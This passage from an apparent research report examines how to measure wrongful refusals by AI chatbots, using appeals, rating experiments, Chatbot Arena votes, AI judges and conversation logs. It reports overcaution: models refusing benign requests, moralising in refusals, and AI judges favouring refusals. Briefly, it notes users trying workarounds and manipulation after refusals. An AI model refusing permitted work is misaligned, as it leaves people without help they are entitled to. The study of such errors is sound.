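Anthropic lets users appeal account bans. For the second half of 2024, Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million banned accounts, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 overturned bans. In the first half of 2025, it banned 690,000 accounts, received 35,000 appeals and overturned about 1,000 bans. In the following six months, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans.

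Between 3% and 4% of these appeals succeeded, compared with 81% of those to Medicare Advantage insurers. This doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic's bans are more accurate than the insurers' denials, because a spammer may need very little effort to appeal, whereas a doctor who appeals for a patient has reason to pick strong cases. The reversals from 2024 suggest that at least 0.14% of the bans were mistaken. This minimum holds only if the reversed bans were issued in the same six months as the reversals, and an appeal that succeeds in July may concern an account that Anthropic banned in June.

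These appeals also concern accounts rather than refusals. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes both channels for user reports and the company's own detection systems. Confirmed reports of harmful content would help measure the opposite error, since Agarwal and colleagues show that they set a minimum for the number of violations a system has missed.

Developers offer some professionals verification in advance instead of an appeal afterwards. Organisations can apply to use Anthropic's Mythos, and OpenAI announced a scheme for security work in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported plans to extend OpenAI's scheme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI now offers eligible users "reduced refusals" for authorised defensive work under the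 name Daybreak Trusted Access. The scheme does not remove all refusals, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*.

According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*, individuals who want access need a paid plan, stronger account security and a physical security key, and must verify their identity. Legitimate applicants can fail verification. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes getting into Anthropic's verification programme at once but not OpenAI's, where support staff said they could not escalate the case. This is one person's account, but it shows that a verification scheme needs its own appeals process.

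If a verified user now gets answers to questions that the model used to refuse, this does not count as a reversal, because the company knows more about the user and applies looser rules. But the records could help estimate how many legitimate users are turned away by justified refusals, which an audit of refusals cannot measure. Suppose OpenAI found that 5,000 verified defenders had previously been refused help with work that it now allows. If the verification is sound, the ordinary rules had hindered at least 5,000 people with a legitimate purpose, even if every refusal was right given the information the model had. As with appeals, the true number could be much higher, because many people would not get verified.

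## Ratings and votes: how people judge refusals they are shown

In a rating study, everyone who sees a refusal has to judge it, so the results don't depend on who chooses to speak up, as complaints and appeals do. Researchers can also choose which refusals to show. This lets them test whether people rate wrongful refusals lower than justified ones, which must be true for a low rating to be evidence of a mistake.

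### The same question with two motives

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, ran an experiment with 480 people in the United States. They paired each harmless-sounding question with a benign motive and a harmful one. For example, "How do vaccines work?" could come from a medical student with an assignment or from someone writing a speech that falsely calls vaccines harmful. GPT-4o drafted the questions and motives, and the researchers kept those whose labels were confirmed by both GPT-4o and at least five of six human annotators. The experiment used 20 of the 45 questions that passed, covering dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy.

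Each participant acted out eight scenes, half with a benign motive and half with a harmful one. For one group, the chatbot answered fully when the motive was benign and refused when it was harmful. For the other group, it did the reverse. Everyone therefore saw four full answers and four refusals, each refusal in a different style. Participants rated the response after each scene on several seven-point scales, producing 3,840 rated responses.

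The table shows how far each style's average rating was from that of a full answer.

| Style of refusal | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compliance (a vague, general answer) | −1.41 | −0.62 | +1.11 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | −1.45 | +2.31 |
| Refusal with related, safer information | −2.74 | −1.71 | +2.27 |
| Direct refusal without a reason | −3.45 | −2.36 | +2.85 |

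Participants liked full answers best and direct refusals least. Compared with full answers, partial compliance lowered satisfaction less than half as much as direct refusal did. The partial answers in this experiment were deliberately vague and never mentioned that anything was missing, but participants still rated them slightly more transparent than refusals that gave a reason. When asked about transparency, they may have been rating how cooperative the response felt.

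### How much the motive mattered

Zheng and colleagues concluded that the style of a response largely determines how users experience it, while the users' motive has a negligible effect. Style explained about 22% of the variation in ratings of ethical appropriateness, and motive explained only 0.04%.

The figure for motive averages over refusals and full answers, so it can't show whether people rate justified refusals better. The published coefficients imply that participants with a harmful motive rated refusals 0.45 points more appropriate than participants with a benign motive did, and full answers 0.31 points less appropriate. These effects offset each other in the average.

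A second regression allowed the effect of motive to differ between styles. Zheng and colleagues concluded from its interaction terms that people with a harmful motive resent refusals more than people with a benign one. But those terms mean little on their own, because the regression also has a term for whether the response suited the motive. In this experiment, style and motive fully determine that term, so the software can divide one effect between several coefficients in many ways, and only their sum is meaningful.

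Compared with satisfaction with a full answer to a benign request, satisfaction with a direct refusal was 3.94 points lower when the motive was benign (−3.14 − 0.80 = −3.94) and 3.28 points lower when it was harmful (−3.14 + 0.47 − 0.61 = −3.28). People with a harmful motive were therefore 0.66 points more satisfied with being refused, the opposite of the published interpretation. The next table gives the same difference for every style.

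| Style of refusal | Satisfaction, harmful minus benign | Appropriateness, harmful minus benign | Frustration, harmful minus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | +0.66 | +1.08 | −0.49 |
| Refusal with a reason | +0.62 | +0.64 | −0.34 |
| Refusal with safer information | +0.21 | +0.30 | −0.24 |
| Partial compliance | −0.02 | −0.21 | −0.04 |

People judged a refusal somewhat less harshly when they knew their purpose was bad, especially if the refusal was blunt. When the AI partially complied, their purpose made almost no difference.

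Style still mattered much more than motive. A vague answer to someone with a benign motive scored 1.56 points lower on satisfaction than a full answer, while a direct refusal to someone with a harmful motive scored 3.28 points lower. A developer who looked for mistakes by sorting responses from least to most satisfying would find the direct refusal long before the vague answer.

The experiment measured whether people accept a refusal more readily when they privately know their motives are bad. It didn't compare justified refusals with wrongful ones, because the questions didn't reveal those motives. Given the information the chatbot had, refusing to explain vaccines would be wrongful whoever asked. Measuring how people react when the request itself is visibly dangerous requires different data.

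### Votes in Chatbot Arena

On the website Chatbot Arena, people enter their own prompt, read responses from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, excluding longer conversations because users might have been refining their requests or trying to get round a refusal.

Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a classifier, which correctly classified about 88% of responses it had not been trained on. It distinguishes ethical refusals, which concern harm, law or propriety, from technical refusals, where the model lacks the ability or information. It also identifies answers with an ethical caveat.

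| Response | Number | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Answer with an ethical caveat | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

The last column matters because a refusal does better when the other model also refused. When the other model gave an ordinary answer, an ethical refusal won one vote in 25.

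Pasch used OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as violence, hate and illegal activity, to test whether voters were more forgiving of refusals when the request was plainly dangerous. The tool flagged 796 of the prompts that had received an ethical refusal, and those refusals won 11% of the time and lost 43%. Refusals of the 1,859 unflagged prompts, which included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games, won 7% of the time and lost 55%.

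Voters were most forgiving of refusals about illegal activity, which won 15% of the time and lost 34%. Refusals of prompts that the tool had flagged for violence won 5% of the time and lost 57%, slightly worse than refusals of unflagged prompts.

These differences are only a rough guide to how people judge justified and wrongful refusals. An automatic flag is not an expert's verdict, so the 70% of refusals where the tool flagged nothing were not necessarily wrongful. The other model is also more likely to refuse a visibly dangerous prompt, and a voter who sees two refusals has little reason to prefer either. Ties were more common for flagged prompts, at 45% compared with 38%, so some of the apparent tolerance may reflect the other model also refusing.

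### Blaming the decision for the wording

Ethical and technical refusals both leave the user without an answer, but ethical refusals did much worse. Pasch suggests people accept a technical limit as a fact about the software but hear an ethical refusal as a judgement on themselves. Another, simpler reason may be that voters sensibly prefer a technical refusal to a made-up number when someone asks for, say, today's gold price.

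The wording of many refusals makes Pasch's explanation plausible. Li and colleagues recorded how often refusals took a "negative stance", meaning that they described the request or the user's intention as inappropriate, harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong. For 13 of the 16 models, 55% to 91% of refusals did this. The rate was 4% to 11% for GPT-4o and two Llama models from Meta, which mostly gave no reason for refusing.

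Models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, compared with 0% to 4% for those released in early 2026. An apology doesn't necessarily make a refusal less moralising, though. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, analysed the language of chatbot refusals and found that they tend to raise the social stakes despite opening with an apology.

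Li and colleagues used only harmful prompts, so most of the refusals that moralised were probably justified. Even on suicide and self-harm, where clinical guidance recommends a nonjudgemental attitude, about 40% of refusals described the request or intention as wrong. Li and colleagues did not test how users react to this, but someone in distress who asks about a method of self-harm, reads that the idea is wrong, and clicks thumbs-down may be objecting to the reproach and not to the refusal. A developer who took the click as a sign of overcaution might loosen the policy when the right fix was a kinder message.

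Experiments confirm that wording can change ratings when the decision stays the same. Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, compared four styles of denying a request: a brief denial with no reason, a factual one, one that diverts the user to something else, and one that expresses an opinion. One study tested denials based on technical limits, and another tested denials based on social policy. Participants found the brief denial more frustrating and less useful, relevant and appropriate, and they generally appreciated the diverting style.

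In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants rated a refusal 0.91 points higher on ethical appropriateness when it came with a reason. That is about twice the 0.45-point difference between harmful and benign motives. Asking users whether a refusal was appropriate, instead of whether they were satisfied, is therefore not enough to separate their view of the decision from their view of the wording.

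Pasch also found that ethical refusals won more often when they were longer or closer in meaning to the prompt. An extra standard deviation of length was associated with a win rate 9 percentage points higher. Length itself may not be the cause, because longer refusals may contain reasons or alternatives.

In a real product, the wording of a refusal is often linked to the decision to refuse, because models phrase refusals differently for different subjects. Li and colleagues found that refusals about sexual and violent harms were the most explicit and the least likely to include substantive alternative help. Users who rate those refusals badly could be reacting to a mistaken policy, to curt wording, or to a correct decision that frustrated them. A developer could separate these explanations by randomly assigning the wording of refusals, then comparing ratings of justified and wrongful refusals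 that used the same wording.

### Rejection by a machine

Ratings also depend on who delivers the refusal. CUHK Business School's *AI vs. humans* describes customer service experiments by Hao Shen, Ji Xiong and Shubin Yu. In one, 200 university students in south China received gift vouchers from a fictitious company and could ask a chatbot or a human representative for a different gift. Everyone got the default gift, but the students took the rejection better when it came from the chatbot.

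The researchers' explanation is that people expect chatbots to follow fixed rules, so they don't take a chatbot's rejection as unwillingness to help. In line with this, customers also gave a chatbot less credit than a human for granting a request. They found an emotional apology less sincere from a chatbot than from a human, but an unemotional apology seemed equally sincere from either.

The Chatbot Arena votes don't contradict this, because voters there were comparing two machines. But an AI assistant may lose some of this protection if it appears to be making its own moral judgement. Most of the refusals that Li and colleagues classified gave harm or ethics as the reason, and few cited the provider's rules. Users might resent a refusal less if it cited a rule, but they may not believe that a general-purpose assistant, which can discuss almost anything, is as inflexible as a gift-voucher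 chatbot.

Low expectations can also hide mistakes. A customer who assumes that a chatbot can only follow rules may react as mildly to an unnecessary refusal as to a correct one, so mild reactions are poor evidence that a chatbot's refusals are right.

### AI judges disagree with voters

Developers often replace human raters with a language model that compares two responses. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, asked GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B to judge the comparisons that people had voted on in Chatbot Arena.

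| Outcome | Human voters | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusal won | 8% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusal lost | 51% | 50% | 58% |
| Technical refusal won | 16% | 27% | 24% |
| Technical refusal lost | 46% | 59% | 66% |

The AI judges chose ethical refusals more than three times as often as people did. This was partly because they declared far fewer ties, so ethical refusals still lost about as often as they did with people. But the difference persisted after Pasch adjusted for response length and whether the other model had refused. After these adjustments, people penalised ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both AI judges did the opposite. An ethical refusal reduced the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with human voters, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. A technical refusal reduced it by 20, 20 and 29 points, respectively.

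Pasch calls this tendency moderation bias and suggests that companies' safety training may have taught the AI judges to favour refusals, though the data can't establish the cause. Pasch takes no position on whether the people or the AI judges were right. A judge that generally approves of refusals is no better at finding wrongful ones than a voter who generally dislikes them.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether automated raters respond to the user's motive. They used GPT-4o and five reward models, which score responses so that developers can use the scores to train other models. On the harmless-sounding questions, most of these raters preferred full or partial answers when the motive was benign, and direct refusals or refusals with reasons when it was harmful. Their preferences differed much more between the two motives than the human participants' did.

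However, the automated raters often gave their lowest scores to partial compliance, the form of refusal participants liked most. The raters also disagreed with one another. On a second set of 440 questions that sound harmful, two reward models ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while the others ranked it lower. A developer who switched from human ratings to a reward model would therefore get a different idea of which refusals to fix, and that idea could depend on which reward model they chose.

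### What raters and voters have at stake

People who act out an assigned scenario lose nothing when a chatbot refuses. Someone pretending to plan a Ponzi scheme may even approve of the refusal because they judge it by their own morals, whereas a real fraudster would only be annoyed. This could exaggerate the difference in reactions between people with harmful and benign motives. The experiment may also understate how much wrongful refusals annoy people, since a participant who imagines being a science teacher has no real lesson to prepare. Zheng and colleagues could not check whether participants stayed in their roles.

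Voters in Chatbot Arena write their own prompts, but they may not need the answers. Some may type a dangerous request just to see which model complies. One such voter might vote for the refusal because it passed the test, and another might vote for the answer because it was more interesting. The record shows only which response each voter chose.

Voters also see what they didn't get from the model that refused, because the other model's response is next to the refusal. Someone using an ordinary assistant sees only the refusal, and may assume that any assistant would have refused. The votes could therefore exaggerate how much a refusal bothers people in daily use. Logs can help researchers study the separate question of what users do after a refusal in their own conversations.

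Votes also depend on the mix of prompts people send. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from the same site, now called LMArena, to model which response people prefer and whether they choose to send risky prompts. They found that proprietary models give better responses but refuse more often, which lets lower-quality open-source models compete for users with risky prompts. A model can therefore gain votes by refusing less often, and the size of the gain depends on how many people bring such prompts to the site.

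Like complainers, raters and voters don't suffer the harm an answer may do to others, so a voter can reward a model for writing a convincing phishing email. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, participants with a harmful motive were only 0.33 points less satisfied with a full answer than those with a benign motive. The researchers had screened the answers for harmful content, so the participants weren't approving of real harm. But their satisfaction mostly reflected whether they got what they had asked for, as it does for many real users who rate responses.

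### How large is the gap?

The votes allow a rough estimate of *a*, the chance of a bad reaction after a wrongful refusal, and *b*, the chance of one after a justified refusal. The estimate assumes that every refusal of an unflagged prompt was wrongful, every refusal of a flagged prompt was justified, and a lost vote counts as a bad reaction. Under these assumptions, *a* is 55% and *b* is 43%, so a lost vote multiplies the odds that a refusal was wrongful by 55/43, or about 1.3.

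In World B, where 20% of refusals are wrongful, a lost vote would raise the chance that a refusal was wrongful to 24%. A complaint raised it to 60%, but only because the example assumed users were six times as likely to complain after a wrongful refusal as after a justified one.

The ratio also depends on the subject of the justified refusals. If they all concerned illegal activity, the ratio would be about 1.6, and a lost vote would raise the chance that a refusal was a mistake to 29%. If they all concerned violence, the ratio would be slightly below 1, and a lost vote would slightly lower that chance.

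All these estimates could be too low because the flags separate justified refusals from wrongful ones imperfectly. Some refusals of unflagged prompts were surely justified, and some refusals of flagged prompts may have been wrongful. The estimates could also be too high because the other model probably refused flagged prompts more often.

With a gap this small, a slight change in wording can badly distort an estimate of the wrongful share. With these values of *a* and *b*, refusals in World B would lose 0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 43% = 45.4% of votes. Suppose the company makes its refusals curter, and this raises the loss rate by 3 percentage points for justified and wrongful refusals alike. Refusals now lose 48.4% of votes. With the old values of *a* and *b*, the formula from the statistics section gives a wrongful share of (48.4 − 43)/(55 − 43), or 45%, although the true share is still 20%.

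## Conversation logs: what users do after a refusal

Unlike ratings and votes, conversation logs record what people do when they use an assistant for their own purposes, without being asked for their opinion. Kireyev's *RAW*, the most detailed analysis of such logs, estimates how many users stop talking to a model because it refused them, excluding those who would have stopped anyway.

### Using chance to measure the effect of a refusal

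In the logs of Koala-13b, a small open model from 2023, Kireyev found that users were 3 percentage points less likely to send another message after a refusal than after an answer to a similar request. The gap across all conversations was 21 points, but that figure is misleading because models mostly refuse risky requests, and people who make risky requests are less likely to continue whatever the response.

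The method relies on the fact that a model can, by chance, refuse a request in one conversation and answer it in another. For example, ten conversations contain the same word-for-word prompt asking GPT-4-Turbo for an episode of a cartoon series in which a character hypnotises her cousin. The model refused nine times and complied once. Chance largely determined which user got the episode, much as it determines who gets a treatment in a randomised experiment.

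Few prompts have an exact twin, so the full method works as follows.

1. Take conversations with one version of a model, and keep those in which OpenAI's moderation tool gave the first message a risk score above 0.01. Models seldom refuse the rest.
2. Have a language model judge whether the first response was a refusal.
3. Record whether the user then sent another message, which Kireyev calls re-engagement.
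4. From the wording and risk score of the first message, estimate *p*, the chance that the model would refuse it, and *m*, the chance that the user would continue after an answer.
5. For each refused conversation, subtract *m* from *Y*, which is 1 if the user continued and 0 if not.
6. Do the same for the answered conversations, where any difference shows that *m* was too high or too low. Use these differences to correct the result, giving more weight to requests that the model was likely to refuse.

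With *n* refused conversations, the estimated effect of refusing is

(1/*n*) × [sum over refused conversations of (*Y* − *m*) − sum over answered conversations of (*Y* − *m*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)].

One of the people whose cartoon request was refused did not continue, and *m* was 0.29, so that conversation adds −0.29 to the first sum. The person who got the episode didn't continue either, and *m* was 0.37 and *p* was almost 0.5, so the correction is about +0.37. This pair alone provides no evidence that refusing drives people away. But refusing reduced the chance of another message by 13.4 percentage points over all 36,410 conversations with that version of GPT-4-Turbo.

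The estimate is sound only if nothing besides the prompt's wording and risk score affects both the refusal and the user's next step. Kireyev calculated that, for six of the 13 main estimates, a hidden influence would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the result. Weaker influences could overturn some of the others.

The method also works only if a model answers some requests and refuses similar ones. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its riskier prompts, often so predictably that there were too few comparable answers for a precise estimate. The evidence therefore comes mainly from borderline requests and is of little use for understanding requests that a model always refuses.

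### Thirteen estimates

Kireyev used WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations from the website behind Chatbot Arena. Some WildChat samples came from general traffic. Others, labeled "risk-selected" in the table, were selected to include as many prompts as possible with a risk score above 0.01. Thirteen combinations of model and sample had enough data for a precise estimate.

| Model and sample | Refusals | Continued after refusal | Would have continued after an answer | Difference in points (95% interval) |
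|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023, risk-selected | 884 | 17% | 34% | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) |
| GPT-4-Turbo, November 2023, risk-selected | 5,943 | 14% | 27% | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) |
| Vicuna-33b, LMSYS | 600 | 18% | 30% | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) |
| GPT-4-Turbo, January 2024, risk-selected | 2,311 | 21% | 31% | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) |
| GPT-4o, general | 540 | 11% | 18% | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) |
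| Vicuna-13b, LMSYS | 537 | 22% | 30% | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) |
| GPT-4o, risk-selected | 1,952 | 7% | 10% | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) |
| GPT-4o-mini, risk-selected | 766 | 10% | 15% | −4.9 (−11.5 to +1.8) |
| Koala-13b, LMSYS | 898 | 8% | 11% | −3.1 (−6.4 to +0.2) |
| GPT-4o-mini, general | 978 | 2% | 3% | −1.0 (−2.4 to +0.4) |
| GPT-4.1-mini, risk-selected | 2,994 | 1–2% | 1–2% | −0.2 (−0.7 to +0.3) |
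| Llama-13b, LMSYS | 1,226 | 7% | 7% | +0.3 (−1.2 to +1.8) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, risk-selected | 2,613 | 32% | 24% | +8.2 (−5.9 to +22.2) |

The paper reports the differences between the percentages of users who continued after an answer and after a refusal, but not the percentages themselves. Its test of labelling errors lets us calculate them. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo, that test implies that refusals stopped 48.7% of the users who would otherwise have continued. If that is a drop of 13.4 percentage points, about 27% of users would have continued after an answer, and about 14% did after a refusal.

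The first seven rows show statistically significant drops of 3 to 17 points, and the other six show no clear effect, for different reasons. Almost nobody continued with GPT-4.1-mini even after an answer, so refusals could hardly lower that number. With GPT-3.5-turbo, many conversations came from the same people, which makes the estimate very uncertain. Llama-13b had no safety training, and Kireyev suggests that refusals discourage people mainly in models that have had it.

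The two rows for GPT-4o, which come from the same version of the model, differ partly because people in general traffic were also more likely to continue after an answer. The losses were 7.6 and 2.9 points, but as a proportion of those who would have continued they were 42% and 29%, which are much closer. The remaining difference isn't simply due to riskier requests, since the typical risk score was slightly higher in general traffic once Kireyev had removed the harmless prompts from both samples.

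The drop also became smaller over three successive versions of GPT-4, from 17.4 to 13.4 to 9.8 points. The intervals overlap, and both the users and their requests changed over those months, so this may not mean that OpenAI's refusals were improving. Wording may have played a part too. For the November 2023 version, the drop was 16.6 points after short refusals and 9.6 after long ones, although these intervals overlap as well.

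### The reaction mix

Kireyev also had a language model classify the next message of every user who continued after a refusal. The paper reports each category only as a share of these messages, but dividing the number of messages in each category by the total number of refusals in the 13 samples gives the share of refusals that led to each reaction.

| What the user did next | Conversations | Share of refusals |
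|---|---|---|
| Sent nothing more | 19,196 | 86% |
| Retried or rephrased the request | about 1,550 | 7% |
| Attempted a workaround | about 520 | 2% |
| Sent an empty message | 395 | 2% |
| Changed the subject | about 260 | 1% |
| Complained without retrying | about 210 | 1% |
| Said thanks, made small talk or did something else | about 110 | 0.5% |
| Total | 22,242 | 100% |

This mix is an average over very different samples. Only 1% to 2% of users continued after a refusal from GPT-4.1-mini, compared with about 32% for GPT-3.5-turbo, whose sample also supplied nearly all of the empty messages. The mix covers only the first message after a refusal, so someone who retried and then complained counts as a retry. The complaints are messages to the model, and neither collection shows how many people clicked a feedback button or wrote to the company.

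### Most silence would have happened anyway

Although 86% of refused users fall silent, most of them would probably have stopped there anyway, because most conversations in these logs also end after one answer. With the November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo, the conversation ended after about 86 of every 100 refusals. About 73 of those 100 conversations would have ended there even if the model had answered, so the refusals added only about 13 silent users. The same calculation for all 13 samples suggests that about 81 of every 86 silences would have occurred anyway, though several of the estimates behind it are very uncertain.

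These are net figures, because refusals also lead some people to stay and ask again when they would have left after getting an answer. The number of people who stopped because of a refusal is therefore probably higher than the net figure, but the logs can't show by how much.

Search engine researchers have studied a similar problem for years. They used to treat a search without a click as a failure. In *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (2009), Li, Huffman and Tokuda pointed out that someone who searches for the weather in New York may read the forecast on the results page and leave satisfied, which they called good abandonment. They examined Google searches that were followed by no click or further search within 24 hours, and judged whether an ideal results page could have met the user's need. The share of searches that such a page could have satisfied ranged from 19% for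 computers in Japan to 55% for phones in the United States. These are upper limits on good abandonment, because the actual results page did not always contain the answer.

AI answers on results pages have made clicks even less informative. For *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), trained judges at Microsoft watched recordings of whole search sessions. They considered 53% of 1,895 abandoned searches successful. The sample deliberately included many difficult sessions, so this is not the rate for ordinary searches.

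Hwang and colleagues then tried to identify successful abandonments automatically, using scrolling, reading time and later searches. Their model averaged 68% accuracy across successful and unsuccessful abandonments, where guessing would get 50%. Public chat logs have no recordings or scrolling data, so it should be even harder to tell from them whether a user who stopped replying was satisfied.

Good abandonment is probably common after an answer and much rarer after a flat refusal. Some refused users leave with what they needed, such as those who were offered a safer alternative or only wanted to test the model. But many who would have left satisfied after an answer must have left without getting one. Kireyev's method counts these people as unaffected because they send no further message in either case. Refusals could therefore have a small effect on re-engagement but a large effect on satisfaction.

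Users who stop replying after a refusal may also have retried in a new conversation. In the sample for the November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo, 93% of conversations came from internet addresses that appeared more than once, and people often repeated nearly the same prompt across conversations. When someone does this after a refusal, the first conversation still counts as ended, so the 7% who retried within the same conversation are a minimum estimate of how many users retried.

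Other users give up. *MonitrLLM* (2026) collected transcripts along with participants' own accounts of the outcome. After a long coding session, one participant wrote that it felt like "too much work to continue troubleshooting". In the transcript alone, giving up would look the same as finishing the task.

Despite this ambiguity, some current systems treat leaving as clear evidence of failure. *TRACE* (2026) describes software that looks for dissatisfied users of AI agents. The software gives full weight to both an abruptly ended session and a thumbs-down, and less weight to a rephrased question. Such a rule could mark most refusals and most answers in Kireyev's logs as failures.

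### Why a retry doesn't reveal intent

Developers of voice assistants have long used rephrasing as a sign that something went wrong. Park, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback*, used it to correct Amazon's Alexa. For example, a customer might ask for a song, cut off the response, rephrase the request and then seem content. Their system assumes that Alexa interpreted the second request correctly and that both requests meant the same thing, so it uses the second interpretation as the correct label for the first request. In a comparison of 2,000 requests, the retrained Alexa interpreted the request better than the old one in 367 cases and worse in 196. Most of the rest were ties.

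The Alexa rule works because customers know which song they meant. A refused user also knows what they wanted, but whether the model should provide it depends on the policy. If a developer applied the rule to refusals, every disguised request that got an answer would count as evidence that the model should have answered the original.

Even with voice assistants, a similar second request often doesn't mean the first one failed. *Predicting Causes of Reformulation in Intelligent Assistants* (Sano, Kaji and Sassano, 2017) examined 1,000 pairs of similar requests to a Japanese assistant. An expert found no error before the second request in 38.7% of the pairs. For example, someone might ask for today's weather and then for tomorrow's, and software that compares the words could count the second request as a rephrasing.

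Chatbot users who continue a conversation usually repeat or reword their request, whether the chatbot refused or answered it. In Kireyev's data, 58% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or rephrased the request, while 83% of those after an answer repeated or refined it.

People are also more likely to retry if they think it will help. Sano and colleagues found that only 1.4% of the errors that led users to rephrase involved a request the assistant had said it did not support. In an earlier study of a different assistant, such requests made up 14% of all errors. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that people tend to give up when they are told something is impossible. An AI company could therefore reduce retries by making its refusals sound more final, even if they were no more accurate.

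People can react differently to the same failure. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (2019) gives the example of Alexa mishearing the band name Imagine Dragons. One customer might repeat the name more clearly, while another might settle for pop music.

A retry shows that the user still wants the content, but people with good and bad purposes may both want it, and either can claim, for example, to be a nurse. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests whether models become helpful once a user has explained a harmless purpose, and treats the exchange as "collaborative repair". This test is fair because the researchers know the purpose, whereas a developer reading a log has only the user's explanation.

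Detail that a user adds after a refusal can help if someone can check it, or if it changes which answer would be safe. A user who asks how to treat a wound and then says she is two days from a road has given the model a reason to say more. But a count of retries isn't enough to tell who is asking or whether the first refusal was a mistake.

### Workaround attempts

In Kireyev's data, about 20% of the non-empty messages after a refusal were workaround attempts, such as trying to manipulate or threaten the model, compared with 6.5% after an answer. These attempts seem likely to follow justified refusals more often than wrongful ones, since someone with an innocent purpose can just explain it. The data can't show whether they do, because nobody judged whether the refusals were justified.

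Many exceptions are also likely. People who have seen a model reject honest explanations may learn that pressure works better. Others may test a model for fun and have no use for the answer. The classification can also be wrong, since a novelist who truthfully says a scene is for a book may look like someone using fiction as a disguise. Treating every workaround attempt as proof of bad intent would therefore hide some wrongful refusals, while assuming that every attempt reflects an unmet need would reward the people the policy is meant to stop.

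A few persistent people can distort the figures. GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model in the table whose refusals seemed to increase re-engagement by much. In that sample, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal were retries or workaround attempts, and 41% of all messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message makes the model respond again, so it can serve as a retry.

When Kireyev matched pairs of similar prompts in this sample, refusals appeared to increase re-engagement by 7.0 points. Using only pairs from different internet addresses reduced this to 1.9 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The apparent increase came largely from users who kept trying. A company that measured engagement by messages per conversation could mistake these repeated attempts for enthusiasm.

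### Complaints and objections in the conversation

Complaints made up 8% of the non-empty messages after a refusal and 1% of those after an answer, so they are more typical of refusals than retries are. But they followed only about 1% of all refusals. *WildReward* (2026), which tries to extract usable feedback from WildChat, found that some users objected to correct refusals.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied a milder form of protest. In conversations from WildChat and ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared chats, they looked at how users replied to responses that contained something checkable. They had a language model sort the replies by whether the user accepted the response and moved on, checked it (for example, by asking for a source), or challenged it by disputing the content or proposing a correction.

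After a refusal, the ratio of challenges to acceptances was about 2.1 times as high as after other responses, and the ratio of checks to acceptances was about 1.8 times as high. When the conversation had begun with a request for information, the figure for challenges was 2.9. These users apparently thought the model could or should have told them more. But Biswas and Lin identified refusals by typical phrases, so some challenges may be about things the model was unable to do. They also left out users who didn't reply, and they stress that readers can't tell from a transcript whether a challenge is correct.

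Changing the subject is less informative because users do it almost as often after an answer (8% of non-empty messages) as after a refusal (10%).

### Can software recognise a dissatisfied user?

A developer could have software estimate from the text whether each user is dissatisfied, rather than counting categories of messages. Researchers usually test such software against the opinions of other readers, who may misjudge how the user felt. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) instead used the users' own reports. In 107 English conversations with ChatGPT, users had marked the responses that dissatisfied them. The task was to find the 17.8% of the 824 user messages that came straight after such a response.

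The researchers scored each method by how well it ranked these messages above the others. Random ranking would score 17.8% and a perfect method 100%. The best methods that used only what the user had written scored about 33%. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored about 26% when given only the user's latest message. Its score fell to about 20% when it was also given the response that the user was reacting to.

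The errors show why the task is difficult. One user asked for "10 more" ideas and then "5 more", but had marked the response in between as dissatisfying. A Japanese user corrected the assistant about which television programme they meant, but had not marked the response as dissatisfying. Sudden changes of topic were just as ambiguous, since people change topic both when they are annoyed and when they have finished. The dataset is small, and the approach that worked best in English had no clear advantage in Polish, Spanish or Japanese.

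Long conversations can be misleading too. One participant in *MonitrLLM* sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation four out of five, but reported only in a separate note that about a tenth of the responses had been inaccurate.

Even software that recognised dissatisfaction would mostly find complaints about things other than refusals. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) sampled responses that users had praised, responses they had criticised, and random responses. Refusals made up less than 3% of every sample, and their share hardly differed between the three types of sample from the same collection. People mostly criticised unsatisfactory answers. To learn about refusals, a developer would have to find them first and then read users' reactions to them.

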